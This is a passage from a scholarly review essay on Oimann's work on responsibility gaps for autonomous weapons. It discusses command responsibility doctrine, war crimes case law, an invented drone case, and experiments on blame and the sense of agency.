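A philosopher could in theory believe in the gap and hold a response-dependent view, but Oimann and Tollon found nobody who does and think the combination very unlikely. Writers usually present the gap as a problem about *being* responsible, while philosophers who start from our practices expect those practices to adapt and see a new kind of harm as a practical challenge. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology.

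Seven authors are too few to support much of this. Only two of them hold response-dependent views, so it isn't surprising that both are on the same side. The missing position is also consistent. Someone could hold that fitting resentment makes people responsible, and that after some killings by autonomous weapons resentment fits nobody. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) comes close to this position. It stresses the need for new norms for assigning responsibility, but also warns that AI agents could flood the economy with activity that has no responsible entity behind it.

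A bigger difficulty is that five of the seven authors supposedly share a response-independent view but still disagree about the gap, so the distinction can't explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich reach opposite conclusions. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* offers a simpler explanation for such disputes, which is that authors mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow mainly asks who deserves punishment, while Himmelreich requires only that someone answer for the decision.

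The distinction is more useful for explaining why Sparrow and Tigard hardly discuss each other's arguments. It also shows what each side still has to explain. In experiments, people are often willing to blame robots. This is a problem mostly for authors who hold response-dependent views, because they need a reason to say that such blame isn't fitting.

Oimann and Tollon suggest Michael McKenna's work as a way forward. McKenna argues that being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other, and that neither comes first. He compares blame to a reply in a conversation, in which a person's action expresses regard or disregard for others and blame responds to it. Oimann and Tollon hope this view could help those who reject the gap to combine their arguments, but they don't apply it to a case. In a hard case, it might well favour those who accept the gap. A commander who took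 every reasonable precaution has shown the dead farmers no disregard, so there would be nothing for blame to respond to, although the families could still demand an explanation.

They also ask for concrete cases, because the debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in general, without specifying what a given system can do. This is good advice, but it is in slight tension with their conclusion that technology is not the problem, since how predictable a weapon is in a particular village depends partly on the weapon.

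The Royal Military Academy's research portal lists seven citations for Oimann and Tollon, but no direct reply seems to have appeared.

### The chapter with Lauwaert

Oimann and Tollon say they are "agnostic" about whether the gap exists and whether anyone can close it. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook on AI, Lauwaert and Oimann argue instead that AI does not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The chapter draws partly on work that Lauwaert published alone between 2019 and 2021, so it is hard to tell how much of the argument is originally Oimann's.

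Lauwaert and Oimann set out three conditions that are together sufficient for moral responsibility. The person must be causally involved in the outcome, be able to weigh the options and decide, and have the relevant knowledge. Ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known better, as with a driver who doesn't know that running a red light is forbidden. Matthias and Sparrow add that the person must still have control once events are under way, but Lauwaert and Oimann reject this condition.

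Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car but knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive, and is therefore responsible. (The published text says that few people, if any, would hold the driver responsible, but this is apparently a slip, since the argument depends on the opposite.) Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know whether or when it will kill civilians, but knows that it could. If it does, the commander is a candidate for punishment.

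Unlike Himmelreich, who keeps the requirement of control and argues that the commander is responsible only for the risk, Lauwaert and Oimann drop the requirement and argue that the commander is responsible for the deaths. If their argument worked, it would supply the moral outcome responsibility that Oimann found missing in her survey.

The epilepsy case is persuasive mainly because the driver seems reckless. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had approved the driving, many people would call the injury an accident. The chapter's comparison with an officer who arms a child soldier has the same weakness, because arming a child is wrong even if the child never fires. Neither example covers a *reasonable* risk that turns out badly, which was also the difficulty for Miller's view. Gong (2025) proposes a similar rule but adds that the people who voluntarily gave up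 control must have expected to benefit personally from doing so. This makes it seem fairer to hold them responsible rather than anyone else, but an expected benefit doesn't make a reasonable risk blameworthy.

The chapter's section heading, "There Is No Responsibility Gap", is stronger than the argument, because Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often that happens depends on how precisely a person must foresee them. Lauwaert and Oimann require only that the commander foresee the kind of accident, such as the killing of civilians, and almost any commander can do that. If the commander had to foresee roughly how likely such an accident was in that place, gaps could be common.

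The chapter would be hard to classify by the method of the Tollon article. Its three conditions sound response-independent, but Lauwaert and Oimann also appeal to "existing moral practice", challenge opponents to show what is wrong with it, and note that such practices can change, which all sounds response-dependent. The two works don't contradict each other, since Oimann and Tollon's argument didn't depend on an answer about the gap. The chapter is harder to reconcile with the 2023 survey, in which Oimann criticised others for inferring responsibility for a harm from responsibility for risking it.

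The chapter and the survey also differ about what would be lost if nobody were responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann consider two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, and they point out that a programmer may be able to do this by correcting the system, without punishing anyone. That is true of a known fault, but fear of blame may also stop people from fielding a bad system.

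The other purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity. They argue that both punishment and funerals do this. A funeral honours the dead person's value, but it doesn't acknowledge that anyone suffered a wrong, since people also hold funerals for those who die in their sleep. A public inquiry or an official apology would come closer to acknowledging a wrong. Neither would provide the retribution that Oimann asked for in 2023, and in the chapter she and Lauwaert no longer treat retribution as essential.

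## Whether commanders can answer for autonomous weapons

Command responsibility already makes officers liable for some killings they neither carried out nor ordered. If an autonomous weapon could count as a subordinate, its commander might answer for what it did. Oimann has written two articles about this idea, one on the law and one, with Adriana Salatino, on the psychology of giving orders.

In her 2023 survey, Oimann explained that command responsibility is attractive because a commander of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would still decide where, when, how and against whom to use force. The doctrine would also spare people who could not have prevented the harm.

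### The doctrine and an invented case

Treaties and courts define command responsibility slightly differently, but Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds three conditions in all the definitions. The superior must have effective control over the subordinate, which means the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. The superior must also have known or had reason to know about the crimes, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

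In a hypothetical hard case, a major sends an autonomous drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack armed fighters. The drone has passed its tests and a legal review, and has flown forty patrols without a mistake. An hour after take-off, the hills block its data link. It then kills four farmers carrying irrigation pipes.

Before take-off, the major could have shortened or cancelled the patrol. Once the link failed, the major could do nothing, and nobody can punish a drone. The major therefore had effective control only if the power to call off a mission beforehand is enough.

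Proving knowledge is a bigger obstacle. The major knew that any learning weapon might attack the wrong people, but courts have required more specific knowledge. In the *Bagilishema* case, the UN tribunal for Rwanda distinguished between knowing about the general situation in the country and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. After forty patrols without incident, the major had no such information. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is stricter with military commanders, who are liable if they should have known about the crimes. Even there, a major who had read the test reports and found nothing wrong would probably not be liable.

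Suppose the major grounded the drone and reported the deaths as soon as they came to light. The law requires only measures that are necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, so the major did not fail to act either and is not liable.

No commander in any other hard case could meet all three conditions either. By definition, nobody in a hard case acted carelessly, whereas a commander who has reason to expect a crime and does nothing is at least careless. A court could convict the major only by dropping the knowledge condition. That would amount to strict liability, which ICC judges ruled out in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba. Command responsibility may still be useful for autonomous weapons, but only where a commander is at fault and prosecutors need a legal way to convict.

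### Effective control over a machine

*Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* appeared online in *Criminal Law and Philosophy* in December 2023. In it, Oimann assumes that sophisticated lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might create responsibility gaps. Oimann asks whether the control condition rules out command responsibility for LAWS from the start or leaves the doctrine worth exploring, and examines how international courts have interpreted control over human subordinates to find an answer.

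The leading case is *Čelebići*, about a prison camp in Bosnia. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based the doctrine on a superior's actual control over subordinates rather than formal position, and defined that control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. In a later case, the tribunal held that even someone without a rank who commands a small group can be a superior. But the *Čelebići* judges warned against convicting people when the link of control is "absent or too remote". A commander may have full formal authority over a drone but no means of stopping it.

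In *Halilović*, the same tribunal held that "substantial influence" over subordinates is not enough if it falls short of effective control. This matters for LAWS because many people influence them. An engineer who selects the training data may affect every attack a drone makes, but that influence alone would not make the engineer a superior.

Enver Hadžihasanović led a corps of the Bosnian army that fought alongside the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of mostly foreign volunteers. The appeals judges accepted that his corps may have benefited from the detachment, but they did not think this showed that he controlled it. They also refused to infer that he controlled the fighters because nobody else had authority over them. This refusal is especially relevant to autonomous weapons, because people are often tempted to blame the commander when there is no one else to blame.

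Critics of extending the doctrine to LAWS think it fails at this stage. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues that it is unclear what effective control over an autonomous weapon would be. The doctrine depends on commanders being able to oversee human subordinates and punish them for violations. Heather Roff goes further, arguing that the control requirement would clear leaders of legal responsibility because they can't control the machines.

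Oimann partly answers this in her notes. She thinks it highly unlikely that any country would want a weapon without restrictions on when and where it may attack. Such restrictions give a commander some power to prevent crimes. She also passes on a reviewer's suggestion that a control program could block a launch unless the system had identified everyone in the blast radius as a combatant. This is less reassuring, because the program would depend on the same software that mistook irrigation pipes for rifles, and would let the drone fire if that software classed the farmers as combatants.

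She also cites Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's point that lower-ranking personnel may understand a technology's risks better than the senior officers who decide whether to use it. This can make the doctrine hard to apply, because it requires the same person to have both control and knowledge. If a technician knows that a drone confuses pipes with rifles but can't ground it, and the major can ground it but doesn't know about the fault, neither meets both conditions. The army could fix this by requiring technicians to report such faults, and an officer who ignored a report could then be blamed in the ordinary way.

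Spadaro rejects the analogy with soldiers altogether. At the trial of Bemba, whom appeals judges later acquitted, the judges listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders, to promote or discipline members of the force, and to send them into battle or withdraw them. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think such signs can also describe a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon, because the commander can withdraw it, replace it or limit it to a certain area. Spadaro answers that armies make these decisions about all their weapons, but nobody suggests the other weapons are subordinates.

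This reply shows that the power to withdraw a weapon doesn't make it a subordinate. Spadaro also argues, less convincingly, that commanders lack effective control over a machine because they can't punish it or hand it over to prosecutors. But the courts define effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish, and the major in the invented case could have prevented the attack by cancelling the patrol.

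### A killing without a crime

Even a commander with complete control would be liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. Thompson Chengeta, a specialist in the law of autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can't commit a crime for which a superior could answer, because it can't act consciously. Oimann mentions this objection in her survey and her article on control. In the article, she adds a reviewer's criticism that Chengeta doesn't fully consider the people who are part of an autonomous weapons system.

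Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid the objection by comparing the machine to a soldier with an excuse. If a soldier with a severe mental disorder kills civilians, a court may find the soldier not guilty and still convict the superior who failed to prevent the killing. They conclude that the subordinate need only commit the outward act for a superior to be liable, so an autonomous weapon's attack on civilians could qualify. Spadaro replies that excuses are for exceptional circumstances, whereas no machine can form a criminal intention.

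Spadaro is probably right about current law, since courts should be reluctant to extend criminal liability by analogy. It is less clear that the difference matters morally. The disordered soldier's superior is to blame for letting a preventable killing happen, regardless of how common such soldiers are. Someone who wants to use the doctrine in a moral argument could therefore accept the comparison, but it would help only if the commander had reason to expect the killing.

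The alternative is to find a human subordinate, such as the drone's operator. Spadaro accepts that superiors can be liable for war crimes by the people who operate, program or develop autonomous weapons. But the superior is liable only if the operator committed a complete crime, including the mental element. For many war crimes the ICC requires intent and knowledge, which its appeals judges have interpreted to mean virtual certainty about future events. An operator who merely knew that the drone might make a mistake would not meet this standard, so the superior would not be liable either.

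According to Spadaro, this changes after the first malfunction, because everyone is then on notice. The superior may have to ground the weapon until engineers have corrected it. This is sensible guidance for commanders, but it is less certain to lead to a conviction, since one mistake in forty-one patrols doesn't make another virtually certain on the next. Prosecutors might have to rely on other war crimes provisions with less demanding requirements.

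Lawyers also disagree about what a convicted superior is guilty of. Most courts have treated command responsibility as a form of liability for subordinates' crimes, but some judges and scholars regard it as a separate crime of omission. The second view would suit autonomous weapons better, because the wrong is the commander's own failure to act. But the commander would then answer for that failure rather than for the deaths, which falls short of moral outcome responsibility.

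### How much a commander must know

Oimann's main objection in the survey was that commanders may not know enough to be fairly blamed. Oimann argued that with LAWS it would be very difficult to say or prove how much a commander should know. A weapon's behaviour depends on how its components interact with each other, with a chaotic environment and with an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable.

Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), raises the same difficulty for the ICC's standard. Saying that commanders should have known assumes that they could have understood the weapon, and many lack the technical expertise. Zamani discusses a remedy from Jonathan Kwik, who recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders understand a system's particular limits instead of having only a vague idea that it may go wrong. This would probably help by turning some apparent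 hard cases into cases of negligence. For example, a commander who had learned that a drone confuses pipes with rifles, and sent it over farmland anyway, would be plainly at fault. But training can't reveal a flaw that the engineers haven't found.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) make the most ambitious recent proposal in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" without changing the treaties. Commanders would have to make sure the systems were properly designed and tested, monitor them, and intervene when necessary. Since it makes no sense to discipline software, the humans responsible for it would be disciplined instead. Programmers, operators and procurement officers could all count as commanders, because each has a form of authority over the system.

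Scharf and Bazzy write mainly about software that recommends targets for people to approve, such as Israel's Lavender. They cite reports that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants, with an error margin of up to ten per cent. An officer who knows that roughly one target in ten may be wrong has the specific warning that the major in the invented case lacked. This makes the doctrine's knowledge condition much easier to meet, and the chain also includes human subordinates, so it may be unnecessary to treat the software as a subordinate.

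The proposal to count programmers as commanders is harder to defend. Scharf and Bazzy justify it by saying that people far from the battlefield can influence the choice of targets as much as any field officer. That may be true, but the *Halilović* judges held that even substantial influence isn't enough for command responsibility. Calling the AI a "digital subordinate" also doesn't establish that a subordinate committed a crime, because Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI lacks the capacity for intent.

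No court had settled any of this by May 2025. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo reported that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system. Bo expects prosecutors to rely increasingly on omissions, such as a failure to supervise, because people will more often be overseeing machines than acting themselves. Bo also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. As airliners became more automated, investigators of some accidents still focused on the pilot, even though the pilot controlled less of the flight. An army could treat its commanders the same way, and this would be easier if courts relaxed the doctrine's requirement of control.

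### Experiments on blame and giving orders

Oimann and Salatino (2025) ask in *Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts* whether psychological evidence supports applying the doctrine to AI. The article, online since July 2024, came from the Royal Military Academy's research project on semi-autonomous weapons. They start with evidence in favour.

People readily treat machines as members of a team. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their PackBot robots, gave them battlefield promotions and mourned them when they were destroyed. Oimann and Salatino think this makes it less far-fetched to regard an AI system as a subordinate. Soldiers can think of a robot this way, but they have also been fond of ships and dogs, and their fondness does not make a ship answerable under the laws of war.

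In a more relevant survey, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave participants in Japan, Germany and the United States a version of Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, and compared it with a version in which a human pilot does so. Many participants were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible. The Japanese participants considered the commander equally responsible in both versions, while the Germans and Americans considered the commander more responsible for sending the autonomous weapon. Ordinary people don't seem to think that a commander escapes blame by using an autonomous weapon.

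Oimann and Salatino then turn to the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own actions and their consequences. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the interval between a movement and its effect. The interval seems shorter to people when they move deliberately than when something else moves their body, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This avoids some of the bias in asking people directly how responsible they feel. An earlier experiment by Salatino and colleagues suggested that working with an autonomous system doesn't weaken people's engagement in morally difficult tasks.

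Experiments on human hierarchies are less encouraging. In a 2018 study by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim. The commander told the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of what happened, when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of it when they gave an order than when they delivered the shock themselves. Responsibility therefore did not simply pass from the person who obeyed to the person who commanded.

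In 2021 Caspar and another group repeated much of this design while recording brain activity with functional MRI and electroencephalography. Areas associated with empathy were more active in people who freely chose to deliver shocks than in commanders who freely chose which orders to give. Both groups had the same power to decide, so carrying out the act seems to matter for empathy. People who only followed orders also showed more activity in these areas than the commanders did.

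Oimann and Salatino infer that commanders of autonomous weapons might likewise have a reduced sense of agency. This goes well beyond what the shock experiments tested. The volunteers were in a laboratory, under no threat, and each also took a turn as the victim. The commander in the experiments ordered a shock to a particular person, whereas a commander of LAWS doesn't choose the individual target.

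Caspar and colleagues' comparison between giving an order and doing the act oneself also doesn't quite match the choice facing an air force that buys autonomous drones, which is between ordering a pilot and launching a machine. On that choice, the 2021 study found that commanders rated themselves as more responsible when ordering a robot than when ordering a human, a result Oimann and Salatino cite among their evidence for the doctrine. These were explicit ratings, so participants may have said what they thought they should. Still, this is the most relevant finding, and it suggests that commanders of machines might feel more responsible than commanders of people.

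### Responsibility left over

Kneer and Christen also found that participants held the commander who sent the autonomous weapon less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. Oimann and Salatino take this as a sign that some responsibility gets lost. A human pilot who commits a war crime is responsible for it, and the commander may be too. If a machine replaces the pilot, the commander may take on some of the pilot's responsibility, but apparently not all of it.

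Oimann and Salatino explain the remaining gap by separating responsibility for deploying a weapon, which the commander has, from moral outcome responsibility. Those who believe the gap is unsolvable want somebody to have all of the moral outcome responsibility, but Oimann and Salatino argue that it cannot be completely transferred. On this view, command responsibility could narrow the gap but never close it.

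Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reply that there are no responsibility gaps. The argument compares what happened with a similar situation in which a human pilot did the killing, and assumes that the same amount of blame must be appropriate in both. They see no good reason to assume this. Oimann and Salatino report the reply but don't answer it.

It is a strong reply. A pilot who deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers has done something much worse than a commander who launched a weapon in good faith, so we should expect participants to blame the commander less. The difference needn't be blame that belongs to someone else. If lightning had killed the soldiers, nobody would look for someone to bear the pilot's share. The idea of leftover blame also fits badly with Oimann's own survey, in which she argued that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

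Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument doesn't show that every such death is acceptable. The families of the four farmers could still object that the army had replaced people who could answer for a killing with a machine that can't. But they would be objecting to the decision to use such weapons, and the people who made that decision can answer for it.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

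If commanders did feel less responsible, that would not excuse them. Oimann and Salatino point out that psychologists study whom people blame and how responsible people feel, while moral philosophers ask who can rightly be blamed. An officer who feels nothing after ordering a massacre is still guilty of it. Armies hold commanders responsible partly to make sure they supervise their forces, and this reason applies at least as strongly when commanders feel detached from what their forces do.

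Their historical example is General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops committed many atrocities against civilians and prisoners of war, including the Manila massacre. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, although prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. Yamashita said that he could not control his troops because his communications and command structure had been disrupted, and that he would have punished the culprits harshly if he had known. Two US Supreme Court justices wrote forceful dissents.

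Oimann and Salatino observe that nobody objected to the verdict on the ground that Yamashita didn't feel responsible. The controversy was about whether he had the control and knowledge that blame requires. This supports their point about feelings, but it makes the case a poor model for autonomous weapons. A general who has lost contact with his troops is in much the same position as a major whose drone has lost its data link. If Yamashita's conviction was unjust because he could neither know what was happening nor intervene, convicting the major would be unjust for the same reason.

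They still want philosophers to take the psychological evidence seriously, since a rule can have bad effects on the people who must follow it. They cite research by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, which suggests that people can evade punishment more successfully by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. If the law called a weapon a subordinate, officers might find it easier to use the weapon as a scapegoat, and so might use it more often. Scharf and Bazzy try to prevent this by insisting that only humans can be disciplined, but the phrase "digital subordinate" could still lead a court or the public to think that the machine was partly to blame.
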